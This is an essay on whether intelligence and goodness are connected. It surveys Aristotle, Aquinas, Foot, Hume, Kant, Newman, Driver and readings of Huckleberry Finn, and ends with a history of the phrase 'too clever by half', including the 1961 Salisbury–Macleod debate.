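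This addition makes the theory more plausible, since many clever people who do harm have respectable aims. It also makes wisdom harder to fake. Someone might describe her aims so nobly that we can't tell whether she is wise, but we can often find out whether she lied. Aquinas also says that wrongdoers mostly use deceit, because open violence is more difficult. If he is right, cleverness gives wicked people more opportunities but doesn't make them wicked.

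### Wisdom for ordinary people

The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who helped revive interest in the virtues in the twentieth century, gave a modern version of the view in her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978). She distinguished cleverness from wisdom much as Aristotle did, but added that some people are wise without being clever or well informed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that Foot divides wisdom into two parts. One is knowing how to achieve the general ends of a good human life, such as friendship, marriage, bringing up children and choosing a way of life. Foot thinks anyone who cares enough can acquire this knowledge, without the exceptional intelligence or unusual opportunities that specialised science may require. The other part is knowing what things are worth. A man who chases money or fame at the expense of his family and friends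 lacks this knowledge, because he doesn't realise that he is wasting his life.

Foot argues that wisdom belongs to the will as well as the intellect. If a person could easily have learned something useful to others and didn't bother, that counts against their character. For example, someone who cares about other people will take the trouble to learn first aid, so a bystander who doesn't know how to help an injured man may show a lack of charity even though he would love to help. In that case he is ignorant because he didn't care enough, whereas Socrates thought that people are bad because they are ignorant. Foot also thinks that knowing what things are worth depends on the will, because a person's judgements of value are closely connected to what they are attached to.

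Foot and Aristotle probably disagree less than they seem to about whether a wise person must be clever. Aristotle says that practical wisdom always includes cleverness, but he means any ability to carry out one's aims, such as a grandmother's ability to calm a frightened child. When Foot claims that a wise person need not be clever, she seems to mean the quickness that we usually praise when we call somebody clever. If so, they could agree that wisdom needs some practical ability but not a brilliant mind.

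Foot's claim that anyone who cares enough can become wise is harder to accept. Ruth, the professor who broke bad news so clumsily, seems to have cared. If we say that she would have learned how to do it had she cared more, and say the same about everyone who fails, then caring "enough" just means caring as much as successful people do. It would also be cruel to suggest that people with severe intellectual disabilities fail to become wise because they don't care enough. The claim is plausible about most adults and most everyday decisions, where the usual mistakes, such as neglecting a friend for years, don't come from a lack of intelligence.

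### Whether the view is true by definition

Critics may suspect that Aristotle's claim is true only by definition. If practical wisdom means judging well about everything in life, including what to aim at, then a bad person can't have it. *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI*, a set of teaching notes, shows how strict the concept is by comparing it with pottery. A potter who makes shoddy pots is still practising pottery, but nobody can practise practical wisdom badly, because if it goes consistently wrong we stop calling it practical wisdom. Foot is similarly strict about courage. She admits that a murder may take courage, but she won't call it a courageous act.

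The definition guarantees that a wise person has correct views about what to aim at, but not that only good people have such views. Someone could accept the definition and still think that a selfish person might judge the ends of life perfectly well. A retired judge, for example, might give superb advice. She can tell a young couple which quarrels matter, and she can see that a friend's ambition is making him miserable. She also cheats her own sister out of an inheritance and feels no regret. If there are people like this, good judgement about ends doesn't require goodness.

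Aquinas discusses this kind of case when he answers the objection that many people give good counsel without having the moral virtues. He replies that a prudent person must also judge well and act on that judgement, and that uncontrolled passions get in the way of both. On this account the judge has only part of prudence. That seems a fair description of her, but it partly concedes the point. If prudence includes acting well, someone who acts badly lacks it by definition. Aquinas's other suggestion, that passion spoils her judgement as well as her conduct, is a claim about psychology and could be false, since she might see exactly what she is doing to her sister.

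Everyday experience gives some support to the psychological claim. People who want something badly often persuade themselves that they deserve it, and someone who has spent years flattering powerful people may sincerely come to think that powerful people are the ones worth knowing. *Treatise on Virtue*, a set of course notes on Aquinas, concludes that people of bad will can't generally be expected to see all the facts of a practical situation as good people do, so some disagreements about facts have moral causes. This is worth taking seriously, but anyone losing an argument can abuse the idea by saying that the other side is too wicked to see the truth. Aristotle gives us no way to check, without relying on practical wisdom itself, who sees the situation more clearly.

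### Whether reason only serves the ends that virtue sets

Aristotle says that virtue makes us aim at the right target and that practical wisdom makes us do what leads to it. This sounds like a view usually associated with David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want but not to decide what to want. If Aristotle is read this way, practical wisdom would be little more than cleverness used to satisfy good desires, and a good person's aims would come entirely from her upbringing and temperament rather than from thinking.

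Scholars have argued about this since the nineteenth century. According to *Reason in Action in Aristotle*, Jessica Moss has recently made an impressive case for the Humean reading, and most of its opponents admit that the sentence about the target is awkward for them. The paper argues that they concede too much. Saying that one part of the brain regulates fear while another regulates hunger doesn't imply that the two never depend on each other. Aristotle also says, in very similar words, that virtue makes our decisions right, but he goes on to say that no decision is right without practical wisdom. So when he says that virtue makes something right, he needn't mean that virtue does so alone.

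The Humean reading also leaves Aristotle's original puzzle unsolved. If practical wisdom only finds the means to good ends, a well-meaning person could rely on advice instead, as patients rely on doctors. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* proposes instead that practical wisdom is needed for carrying out a decision as well as for reaching it. For example, a woman decides to offer her brother money because he and his wife have both been out of work for months and interest is building up on their loans. He is proud and will probably refuse. After a short talk at his house, she realises that it would be better to take him out to lunch first. No adviser could have given her complete instructions in advance, because what she should do depends on how he reacts.

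Tact of this sort can't be the whole answer, since a surgeon also needs skill to carry out a decision to operate. The important difference between medicine and acting well is in what counts as success. A patient who takes the right pill by luck is still cured, but someone who copies the sounds of a Spanish speaker perfectly, without knowing the language, hasn't spoken Spanish. The paper argues that acting well is like speaking a language in this respect, because the action has to express an understanding of why it is good. Suppose another sister makes the same offer to avoid looking mean in front of the neighbours. She is clever and has done a generous thing, perhaps very skilfully, but she hasn't acted generously, because she was guided by what the neighbours would think and not by what her brother needed.

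If full virtue already includes practical wisdom, then reason helps to set a virtuous person's aims as well as to achieve them. This is a strong reply to a crude Humean, who thinks that practical wisdom only calculates, but it may not defeat a more careful one. A careful Humean could say that the woman's basic concern for her brother came from her nature and upbringing, and that reason only worked out what this concern required, such as an offer of money or an invitation to lunch. The two sides would then disagree about whether working out what generosity requires is choosing an end or finding a means. On either view, cleverness alone doesn't make anyone wise.

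### Whether practical wisdom is a single trait

In this theory, practical wisdom enables a person to notice what matters in a situation, settle conflicts between virtues such as honesty and kindness, and form an idea of a good life. It also helps to keep emotions in proportion. The philosopher Christian Miller, in *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), asks why we should think one trait does so much. If several separate abilities could do all of this between them, practical wisdom would be redundant. The psychologist Daniel Lapsley raised related doubts that year about whether such a trait fits what developmental psychologists know about how people grow up.

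Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers defend practical wisdom in *Phronesis as Moral Decathlon* (2022). They compare it to an athletic contest that demands several different abilities from the same person. A decathlete can't train for each event in isolation, because the bulk that helps him in the shot put slows him down in the 1,500 metres. He has to develop each ability with the others in mind. Similarly, someone who is very sensitive to other people's feelings but can't weigh them against the truth will often lie to be kind.

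In *Why Practical Wisdom Cannot Be Eliminated* (2024), Mario De Caro, Claudia Navarini and Maria Silvia Vaccarezza argue that being virtuous amounts to having practical wisdom, which is therefore not an extra trait alongside the virtues. They describe it as a kind of ethical expertise. This avoids the charge that practical wisdom is redundant, but it brings them close to the view of Socrates that Aristotle was trying to correct.

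The decathlon comparison shows that a wise person's abilities have to work together, but not that they form a single trait, since a decathlon score is the sum of ten separate results. Psychologists can measure whether the abilities tend to rise and fall together. A study by You and Bebeau found that students' moral abilities were uncorrelated, which counts somewhat against the idea that they do, though the study did not set out to measure Aristotle's practical wisdom. If the abilities vary independently, an intelligent but dishonest person could have several of them. The crooked accountant might be excellent at noticing what other people feel and at keeping her temper. Aristotle's claim that wisdom requires goodness would then be most plausible about one ability, judging what is worth wanting.

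## The view that goodness does not depend on intelligence

The slow, honest accountant takes longer than his colleagues to see what his employer is asking, and then he refuses. Aristotle would ask whether he has enough practical wisdom for his honesty to be a full virtue. Many people would find this question odd. The accountant told the truth when it might have cost him his job, and his slowness seems as irrelevant to his goodness as his height.

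The view that goodness does not depend on intelligence can lead to two claims. The first, about worth, is that a person of modest intelligence can be fully good, and that cleverness does not in itself make anyone a better person. The second, about fact, is that people's intelligence does not help predict how good they are. The first can be true even if the second is false. Being tall, for example, does not make anyone a better person, but a survey might still find that tall people give more to charity, perhaps because they earn more. Hume, Kant and Newman gave different reasons for separating goodness from intelligence, but none of these reasons establishes the second claim.

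### Reason and desire

Moral philosophers have usually told people to follow reason and resist passion. In *Of liberty and necessity* and the two sections after it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that this advice rests on a mistake, because reason alone can't move anyone to act.

Mathematics affects what we do only when we already want something. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt. By reasoning about causes, we learn what leads to what, but we ignore this too unless we care about the cause or the effect. A woman who learns that a certain mushroom destroys the liver will avoid it because she doesn't want to die, while a poisoner who learns the same fact will look for one.

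Hume infers that because reason produces no impulses, it can't resist them either. When people think reason has restrained their anger, another desire has done so, such as kindness to children, which is so calm that they mistake it for reasoning. Desires can't be true or false because, like thirst or height, they don't describe anything. Hume concludes that it isn't contrary to reason for a man to let the whole world be destroyed to save his finger from a scratch. Such a man would be monstrous, but he wouldn't have reasoned badly.

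If Hume is right, extra intelligence would help the crooked accountant hide losses without making her want to stop, much as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. But Hume concedes that correcting a false belief can remove a desire. If I want a piece of fruit because I think it is delicious, and you convince me that it isn't, I stop wanting it. Much wrongdoing also depends on false beliefs. A man who wants revenge because he thinks his neighbour poisoned his dog will drop the plan when the vet finds that the dog had kidney disease instead. If intelligent people notice their mistakes sooner, they may act on fewer baseless grudges. But false beliefs can also prevent wrongdoing, since a would-be thief may hold back only because he wrongly believes that the shop has cameras. Which effect is larger depends on what people basically want, and Hume thought that benevolence was one of our natural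 instincts. His theory of desire therefore gives us no reason to expect that intelligence and good conduct are uncorrelated.

Hume did think that intelligence has something to do with merit. In *Of natural abilities*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he puts good sense on the same footing as the moral virtues, as he says the ancients did. Both are qualities of mind that win people love and esteem. He answers the objection that nobody chooses how clever to be by saying that people have little choice about their courage or temper either. He suspects that moralists separated abilities from virtues because punishment and praise can make people act more justly but can't make a fool sensible.

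On Hume's account, a slow accountant lacks an admirable quality that his clever colleague has. But Hume's list of virtues is broad enough to include wit and cleanliness, and he leaves it to grammarians to decide which qualities count as virtues. We can agree with him that a quick mind is a merit, as a sense of humour is, and still think that it makes nobody more honest.

### The good will and the cool villain

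Kant disagreed with Hume about what reason can do, but he separated goodness from talent more sharply than Hume did. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) begins with the claim that only a good will is good without limitation. He writes that intelligence, wit and judgement are good in many ways, but can become "extremely evil and harmful" in someone whose will is bad.

Kant thinks the same of self-control, which the ancients praised unconditionally. Suppose one man kills his business partner in a rage, while another calmly poisons his with small doses of arsenic over six weeks. Kant says this calmness makes a villain more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes. If calmness were good in itself, it should count slightly in the poisoner's favour, but it seems to count against him.

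Kant also holds that a good will keeps its value when it achieves nothing. Even if someone has so few natural gifts that all her efforts fail, he says, her good will would still shine like a jewel. But she has to use every means in her power, not merely wish.

For Kant, an act has moral worth when the person does it because it is right. A shopkeeper might charge a child the same price as everyone else because he has worked out that a reputation for cheating would drive customers away. That is prudent, but it doesn't show that he is honest. A more intelligent shopkeeper might see the advantages of fair prices sooner, which would make him a better businessman.

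Kant also thinks that it takes very little intelligence to find out what is right. Suppose a man could borrow money by promising to repay it, although he knows that he won't. To work out whether the lie would benefit him, he would have to predict who might discover it and how losing their trust would harm him, and even a shrewd person could get this wrong. But he can tell whether the lie is permissible just by asking whether he could want everyone in difficulty to make such promises. If they did, nobody would believe a promise, and his own would be useless. Kant says that ordinary people use this standard without stating it so abstractly, and that they have as good a chance of being right as any philosopher. They may even do better, since philosophers get distracted by irrelevant considerations.

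The false promise is an easy case, and Kant is more convincing about honesty than about competing duties. For example, a woman may have to decide whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes so that she can keep her job and support her children. If she asks what everyone in her position should do, she still has to work out which features of her position matter.

Kant ties morality to reason more tightly than almost anyone, but his view still supports the claim that goodness does not depend on intelligence. He holds that moral concepts originate in reason, and that the true purpose of reason is to produce a good will. These claims are about having reason at all, not about reasoning well. He says that moral concepts lie in the most ordinary human reason as much as in the most highly trained. Similarly, a person needs a language to tell the truth, but a large vocabulary doesn't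 make anyone more truthful.

Kant holds that moral worth does not depend on intelligence, but he leaves open whether clever people are, on average, morally better or worse than others. He thinks that some personal qualities make a good will's work much easier, and that we need judgement sharpened by experience to apply moral laws. He also calls innocence splendid but easily seduced. When duty conflicts with our wishes, we start to argue that the duty isn't so strict, and philosophy can help us resist such arguments. Kant doubts that we could find out whether clever people are better by counting good deeds, since nobody can be certain, even about himself, that his real motive was duty and not some hidden self-interest.

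### Education and the gentleman

John Henry Newman, an English theologian, was setting up a Catholic university in Dublin in the 1850s, so he had a practical reason to ask whether learning improves people's characters. In *Discourse 5. Knowledge its Own End*, part of *The Idea of a University*, he says that improving character is not the purpose of learning.

Newman imagines critics who complain that philosophers have always promised to make people virtuous and have always failed. Their example comes from Samuel Johnson's *Rasselas*, in which a prince admires a philosopher who lectures on mastering the passions. A few days later, the philosopher's daughter dies of a fever, and he asks the prince what comfort truth and reason can give him now. Newman accepts that learning has failed to make people good, but he thinks it is a mistake to expect it to. "Knowledge is one thing, virtue is another,"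 he writes, and we might as well quarry granite with razors as use human learning to fight passion and pride.

The story from *Rasselas* is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that knowledge doesn't prevent grief, and a father who weeps for his daughter has done nothing wrong. Newman's remarks about Francis Bacon are more relevant. Newman thought Bacon's ideas about science brought food and health to almost everyone, but he also hinted that Bacon was false to his friend and unfaithful in a position of trust.

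Newman thinks a liberal education produces a gentleman, who has a trained mind, good taste and considerate manners. In a passage from a later discourse, reprinted in *A Gentleman* (2019), he says that a gentleman is almost by definition someone who never inflicts pain, and compares the good such a man does to that of an easy chair or a warm fire. A heartless man can also have these pleasant qualities, which look like virtue from a distance.

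A gentleman may mistake his cultivation for virtue. According to a summary of Newman's view on the website Catholic Culture, some cultivated people replace conscience with self-respect. When they behave badly, they are embarrassed at having let themselves down and call themselves fools rather than sinners. Such a person might feel worse about making a clumsy remark than about betraying someone tactfully.

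Newman's claim is also about worth, not fact. He allows that knowledge may be a means to moral progress, or even a condition of it. *'Too Diffident to Define'*, an essay on his portrait of the gentleman, notes that he thought libraries of useful reading were good for "at least parrying the assaults of moral evil", although he said elsewhere that a nap would do as well. Reading can keep a young man away from the card table in the evenings even if it doesn't improve his character. Newman is also writing about education rather than natural intelligence, but if educated people can be heartless, clever people without an education presumably can be too.

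### Good intentions and stupid mistakes

A simpler argument for independence is that most of us know somebody who is kind and fair but not at all clever. National Catholic Register's *Some People Are Too Smart for Their Own Goodness* quotes the theologian Friedrich von Hügel, who told his niece that slow-minded people find it easier to be simple and grateful. The article notes that he may have been a little romantic about this. But the argument doesn't require slow people to be better than others, since one person who is slow and thoroughly good would be enough to show that goodness doesn't require a quick mind.

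An obvious objection is that good intentions do harm when people carry them out stupidly. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted only on her pity, she would keep the doctor away. The law doesn't always excuse such mistakes. *Huckleberry Finn; or, Consequences* explains that the law of negligence, then emerging, made people responsible for harm they caused inadvertently.

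This shows that intelligence makes good people more useful. Whether it makes them better depends on why the harm happened. If the mother believed that the doctor would injure her child, and had no way of knowing otherwise, she made a terrible mistake, but it doesn't seem to reveal a fault in her character. If she suspected that he could help and didn't bother to ask, she was careless with her child's life. Kant required a good will to use every means in its power, which seems roughly the right way to distinguish the two cases. A slow nurse who knows that he is slow can ask a colleague to check the dose, and may do less damage than a clever nurse who is too proud to ask.

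Other people can't always help in this way, because some kinds of care depend on noticing. A man who would gladly help his wife when she is exhausted, but never notices that she is, is not a very caring husband. This is a better objection, since noticing is part of caring and not just a way of acting on it. Kind people do need enough understanding to recognise sadness, but noticing it seems to take attention more than general intelligence. Ruth, the professor who broke bad news to her student so poorly, was presumably intelligent, while a child who struggles at school may be the first to see that her grandmother is sad.

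### Virtues that may require ignorance

Socrates and Aristotle both thought that virtue involves knowing what is good. In *The Virtues of Ignorance*, Julia Driver (2001) argues that some virtues don't require a person to know she is acting rightly, and that others require ignorance. Her examples include impulsive courage and blind charity, which is a tendency not to see other people's faults. Her main example is modesty, which she thinks involves underestimating oneself. On this view, Einstein would have been modest if he had thought he was a great physicist but not the greatest of the twentieth century.

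The blog post *Are there Virtues of Ignorance?* (2009) sets out Driver's argument that a theory of modesty has to explain why it sounds odd to say "I am modest" and how real modesty differs from false modesty. The idea that modest people underestimate themselves can explain both. Saying "I am modest" sounds odd because somebody who realised she was underrating herself would normally correct the estimate. False modesty is different because it involves only pretending to have a low opinion of oneself, without being ignorant of one's worth. Driver counts a trait as a virtue if it systematically does other people more good than harm, and modesty does good by reducing envy and rivalry.

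*A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* (2020) replies that the facts a modest person misses are either worth knowing, in which case her ignorance is a defect, or trivial. Someone who hopes to adopt an orphan, for instance, ought to know whether the child would be better off with her than with anyone else. Missing trivial facts, such as that she can endure mild itches slightly longer than most people, is no intellectual failing, and she can still have the good judgement that Aristotle requires.

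Modesty usually concerns things worth knowing, so the argument depends on the claim that ignorance of such things can't be part of a virtue. That claim is doubtful, because a virtue can have drawbacks, as when courage gets someone killed. The paper's best answer is that we try to talk modest people out of their mistakes, as when a good student underestimates her ability. If her mistake were valuable overall, we ought to leave it alone.

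Driver may also be wrong about what modesty is. Some of her critics think that modest people know their achievements but don't talk about them much. *Demystifying Humility's Paradoxes* argues that "I am humble" is not truly paradoxical, which would remove one of her reasons for linking modesty to ignorance. Even if she is right, ignorance is not the same as low intelligence, since Einstein could have underrated himself and still been highly intelligent. If her argument works, it undermines the idea that virtue always involves seeing things as they are, but it doesn't show whether people of low intelligence are good.

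### Huckleberry Finn

The best-known example of someone who does right while believing it is wrong is Huck, the narrator of Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they get closer to free territory, Huck's conscience torments him, because he has grown up believing that helping Jim means robbing Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls out that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two armed men ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth but can't, so he says that Jim is white and goes back to the raft ashamed of his weakness.

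Bennett points out that all the arguments support Huck's conscience, and that Huck sides with Jim only because of a feeling he never turns into a reason. Bennett contrasts Huck with Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who wrote some first-rate philosophy. Edwards argued that any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad and so deserves eternal torment, and he seems to have felt little pity for the damned. Although Edwards was much better than Huck at moral argument, a runaway slave would have been safer with Huck.

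The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. According to Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, she thinks Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever putting this into words, and that he deserves praise because this is why he protects Jim. On her reading, Huck knows something important, so even an intellectualist might be able to accept that he deserves praise.

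Clarke thinks Bennett and Arpaly are both too kind to Huck, because of how he treats Jim at the end of the novel. Jim is a prisoner in a cabin, and Huck could easily free him, but he goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer, who wants an escape like those in adventure stories. The boys keep Jim there for three weeks and fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Even on the raft, Huck felt sorry for the man who owned Jim's children and not for the children. His beliefs about slavery had shaped his sympathies, so they couldn't reliably correct those beliefs. Clarke concludes that people need conscious moral thinking to overcome assumptions like these. Bennett would partly agree, since he thinks principles protect us from acting badly when our sympathies fail.

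This is good evidence that Huck is not fully virtuous, but what he did on the river still counts in his favor. It also doesn't show that he needed more intelligence. He is quick enough to fool two armed men, and Tom, who has read more books, treats Jim worse. Huck never asks whether slavery itself is wrong, but neither did plenty of clever people in slave-owning societies. As a fictional character, he can show that someone can act well while holding mistaken moral beliefs, but not how often this happens.

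### People with intellectual disabilities

Whether goodness depends on intelligence matters for how we think about people with intellectual disabilities. Suppose a man lives in a supported house and can't manage a bank account. He sits with a housemate when she is crying, and he returns the extra money when a shop assistant gives him too much change. If full virtue requires Aristotle's practical wisdom, we may have to say that he has only good natural impulses. But if goodness doesn't depend on intelligence, he can be as good a person as anyone else, which seems more accurate.

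Kant's theory supports this judgement up to a point. The man can return the money because it isn't his, and if he does, he acts from duty. But some people have disabilities so severe that they can't think about rules at all. Kant's theory seems to imply that such a person has neither a good will nor a bad one, as we might say of a newborn baby. This is no criticism of her, and what other people owe her is a separate question from whether she is virtuous.

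Driver sets no such minimum, because she judges a trait by its effects on others. A woman who can't speak could have virtues by this standard if her affection and trust made the people around her gentler. The drawback is that whether her traits are virtues then depends on the people she lives with. If they exploited her, the same trust might do more harm than good.

Von Hügel thought that people whom others treat as "more or less wanting" are often especially close to God. He meant this generously, but it is a mistake to assume that a whole group is naturally saintly. The man who returned the change might, on another day, take his housemate's chocolate, knowing it was wrong, and blame somebody else. If the staff excuse him because he doesn't know any better, they can't consistently give him credit for returning the change.

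## “Too clever by half” and the view that cleverness endangers goodness

If goodness does not depend on intelligence, clever people have no advantage in being good. Some people suspect that cleverness even makes it harder to be good. English speakers often voice this suspicion by calling somebody "too clever by half", though they don't always mean it as a moral criticism.

### The history of the phrase

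English speakers were using "by half" to mean "by a great deal" more than a thousand years ago, according to Grammarphobia's *The other half of it* (2011). In Richard Brinsley Sheridan's comedy *The School for Scandal* (1777), a young man calls his brother, a hypocrite, "too moral by half". The *Oxford English Dictionary* records "too clever by half" from 1858, in G. J. Whyte-Melville's novel *The Interpreter*, and explains the phrase as "trying too hard to be clever".

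The phrase is older than that. Steinbok (2010), in a message to an American Dialect Society mailing list titled *clever by half*, reported an 1832 example from the medical journal *The Lancet*. Doctors were quarrelling about a new way to break up bladder stones, and a Mr Costello wrote, "You are too clever by half, Mr. Briggs."

"Clever" probably began as a word for physical quickness, and Oxford University Press' *Clever Hans and beyond* (2023) mentions a theory that it first meant "good at climbing". In a bestiary from about 1220, the only medieval text known to contain the word, the devil is "clever" at catching hold of sins. But in New England around 1800, a clever man was an honest or good-natured one, so the word has not always suggested wickedness.

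### What the complaint can mean

Someone who calls a plan too clever by half may just mean that its ingenuity will make it fail. Wiktionary's entry for *too clever by half* gives this sense and quotes Henry James's novel *The Tragic Muse* (1890), in which a man's excess of cleverness has "wrecked most of his attempts". An honest accountant could make this mistake by designing a filing system so intricate that nobody else in the office can find an invoice. She would have shown poor judgement without wronging anyone. The English saying "so sharp you'll cut yourself" is a similar warning.

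The complaint can also be about vanity. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary notes that "clever" can be disapproving when people say it to or about an adult, and that "Don't you get clever with me!" rebukes someone for being quick with words in an annoying or disrespectful way. A man who corrects his host's Latin at dinner may be right, but he cares more about looking clever than about his host's feelings, which is a moral fault, though usually a small one.

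The most serious charge is that somebody is too clever to trust. Of these complaints, only this one implies that cleverness and honesty are at odds. *Too clever by half* (Smokey Stover, 2009), a post on a forum about phrases, lists it as a current meaning, separate from that of a plan that defeats itself. Hippias made a similar complaint when he said that liars are intelligent, "too much so". Because the same words can express all these complaints, a speaker can hint at dishonesty and later say that he meant something milder.

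### Lord Salisbury and Iain Macleod

A famous example comes from a debate in the House of Lords on 7 March 1961. Iain Macleod, the Colonial Secretary, was moving Britain's African colonies quickly towards majority rule. He had proposed a constitution for Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) that would give Africans more seats in the legislature. The colony had about 72,000 Europeans and 2.5 million Africans, but Europeans made up 68 per cent of the voters. Lord Salisbury, a senior member of Macleod's own Conservative Party, thought that Macleod had betrayed the white settlers.

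In the official record, Hansard (1961), Salisbury calls Macleod "a man of most unusual intellectual brilliance" who is also brave and resolute, and then says, "He has been too clever by half." Macleod had played bridge for England, and *Iain Macleod and Decolonisation* (Bogdanor, 2012) reports that he once earned £2,500 a year at cards while his salary was £150. Salisbury said that there is nothing immoral about outwitting your opponents at bridge, but that Macleod seemed to have brought his bridge technique into politics. The settlers believed that he had treated them as his opponents and the African nationalists as his partners.

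Part of the charge is that Macleod overreached. At a conference on Kenya in 1960, he proposed his own constitution, which went much further than the settlers expected, and they felt they had to make the best of it. Salisbury thought this was extremely clever. But the white politicians of Northern Rhodesia had been watching, and they stayed away from their own talks so that Macleod could not outwit them too. If Salisbury was right about their reasons, Macleod's success in the first negotiation spoiled the second. A bridge player doesn't have this problem, because his opponents expect him to try to beat them and will still play the next hand.

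The rest is a charge of bad faith, though Salisbury was slow to admit it. When another peer asked whether he believed in Macleod's "complete insincerity", he said no, and that Macleod simply thought this was the way to negotiate. Two hours later Lord Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, said that the phrase "could not have any other meaning" than that Macleod was disingenuous. At the end of the day's debate Salisbury denied having said that, but added, "I think he was rather unscrupulous, and I will not withdraw that."

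A disingenuous negotiator misleads people about what he thinks, whereas an unscrupulous one might say nothing false but give the other side a complicated plan on a Saturday and demand an answer by Tuesday, which is roughly what Salisbury said the government had done. Lord Hailsham, replying for the government, said that Salisbury was himself "too clever by half" in distinguishing between the two words, and that he, Hailsham, would leave the table if a gentleman at cards took refuge in that distinction (Hansard, 8 March 1961).

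Salisbury had little evidence for either charge. Kilmuir pointed out that in December 1960 Macleod had listed his principles for the new constitution in front of the settlers' own delegates, and that the first was a substantial increase in the number of Africans in the legislature. Macleod had announced his main aim at the start, so he was not hiding much. Lord Silkin, speaking for the opposition in Hansard's *Central Africa*, thought that what Salisbury called cleverness was just great ability, and that everyone in politics is constantly trying to outwit somebody. That is too generous to politicians, since some ways of outwitting people are dishonest, but it does mean an accuser has to say what the dishonest act was.

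The settlers also had a motive for seeing trickery. They were losing power they had expected to keep, and believing that a card player cheated you is less painful than believing you held a weak hand. The Spectator's *Loyalties* (1961), an editorial from that week, argued that ruling groups who lose power always look for somebody to blame. It conceded that Macleod might have seemed too clever at times, but said he had at least used his cleverness to reach a settlement.

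The editorial also said the attack had won Macleod support among Conservatives. Later writers disagree. A 1994 Spectator review of a Macleod biography treats the taunt as the turning point of his career, after which he stopped rising towards the party leadership. Bogdanor also thinks it harmed him, but mentions other causes, including a tactless letter to local party officers and a book defending Neville Chamberlain. Macleod's honesty, courage and brilliance were all on record by then, but his party seems to have held his brilliance against him.

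### Erskine on clever villains and good blunderers

The American scholar John Erskine, in *The Moral Obligation to Be Intelligent* (1915), thought this attitude was peculiarly English. He discussed a line by the Victorian clergyman and novelist Charles Kingsley, "Be good, sweet maid, and let who will be clever." He was startled that Kingsley assumed she had to choose between goodness and cleverness, an assumption he thought only the English, among great nations, would accept as a matter of course.

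Erskine's main evidence is literary. Shakespeare's most intelligent men are villains, like Iago, Edmund and Richard III, or victims, like Hamlet, who seems too thoughtful to live. Shakespeare rewards decent men of no particular intelligence, such as Bassanio. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton gives the finest mind to Satan, who questions and explores, while an angel tells Adam not to inquire too far into the heavens. The hero of an English novel by Fielding, Scott, Thackeray or Dickens is typically a well-meaning blunderer. Good luck rescues him in the last chapter, but Erskine suspects he will soon need rescuing again. Becky Sharp, the cleverest person in Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*, is "of course a bad lot".

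Erskine admits that he is exaggerating to make a point, and some of his examples are weaker than others. He explains away Portia as an Italian import, and he does not mention Rosalind in *As You Like It* or Beatrice in *Much Ado About Nothing*, both quick-witted and good. Nor does he mention Sherlock Holmes, whom English readers had adored for more than twenty years. Writers also have practical reasons to make villains clever. If Iago were a fool, Othello would see through him in the first act and the plot would collapse. Writers in other countries create clever villains for the same reason, and the two seducers in Laclos's French novel *Les Liaisons dangereuses* (1782) are as brilliant and heartless as anyone in Shakespeare.

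Erskine may also misread Kingsley's line. In the rest of the stanza, Kingsley tells the girl to do noble things instead of dreaming about them all day. He may only mean that being good matters more than being clever, and that she can leave cleverness to anyone who wants it. Kant or Newman could agree without thinking that cleverness would harm her. The line is condescending, especially as advice to a girl, but it is closer to the independence view than to the idea that cleverness corrupts.

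### Greek and French suspicion

The conflict between character and intellect appears in Greek literature, although Erskine says it would have been incomprehensible to a Greek. In Euripides' tragedy *Medea*, first performed in Athens in 431 BC, King Creon of Corinth is banishing Medea because her husband has left her for Creon's daughter. He tells her he fears her because she is clever and knows many ways to do harm. Medea answers that no sensible man should have his children taught to be unusually clever. Their neighbours will envy them, she says, because stupid people will think them useless and people with a reputation for learning will resent being outdone.

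Medea is playing on a prejudice that she expects Creon to recognise, so that she seems like its victim. Creon replies that a hot-tempered person is easier to guard against than a clever one who keeps quiet. He then lets her stay one more day, and she uses it to kill him and his daughter with a poisoned robe and crown. Medea complains that people distrust the clever unfairly, but her own actions justify distrusting her.

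The historian Thucydides gives an even plainer example in Book 3 of his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. In 427 BC the Athenians put down a revolt in the city of Mytilene and voted in anger to kill all its men and enslave the women and children. When they had doubts the next day, the politician Cleon urged them to go through with it and told them that ignorance with self-restraint is more useful than cleverness without it. He argued that ordinary people usually run cities better than intelligent ones because they distrust their own judgement and obey the laws, whereas clever people want to seem wiser than the laws and to win every debate. Cleon was an experienced speaker, so his audience could probably understand the idea.

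Later in the same book, Thucydides describes a civil war in Corcyra (modern Corfu), where people came to admire treachery as a kind of intelligence. He remarks that most people would rather be called clever rogues than honest fools, and are proud of the first name and ashamed of the second. This gives Erskine some support, because it suggests that Greeks valued cleverness highly, perhaps more highly than the Victorians did. But Thucydides was complaining about this. He thought that simplicity was a large part of a noble character, and that people in Corcyra had mocked it until it disappeared, so he cannot have thought that intelligence and goodness always go together.

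France also provides evidence against Erskine's claim. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a Genevan living in Paris, became famous in 1750 for his *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts*, which won a prize from the Academy of Dijon. The Academy had asked whether the revival of learning had improved morals. Rousseau answered that people's souls had become corrupt as their sciences and arts advanced. He contrasted learned and decadent Athens with Sparta, and the late Roman Empire with the farmers who founded the Republic. He thought this happened because polished manners hide what people really feel, so nobody knows whom to trust, and because a society that rewards talent stops asking whether a man is honest. He concluded that virtue is a science for simple souls and that its principles are engraved in every heart.

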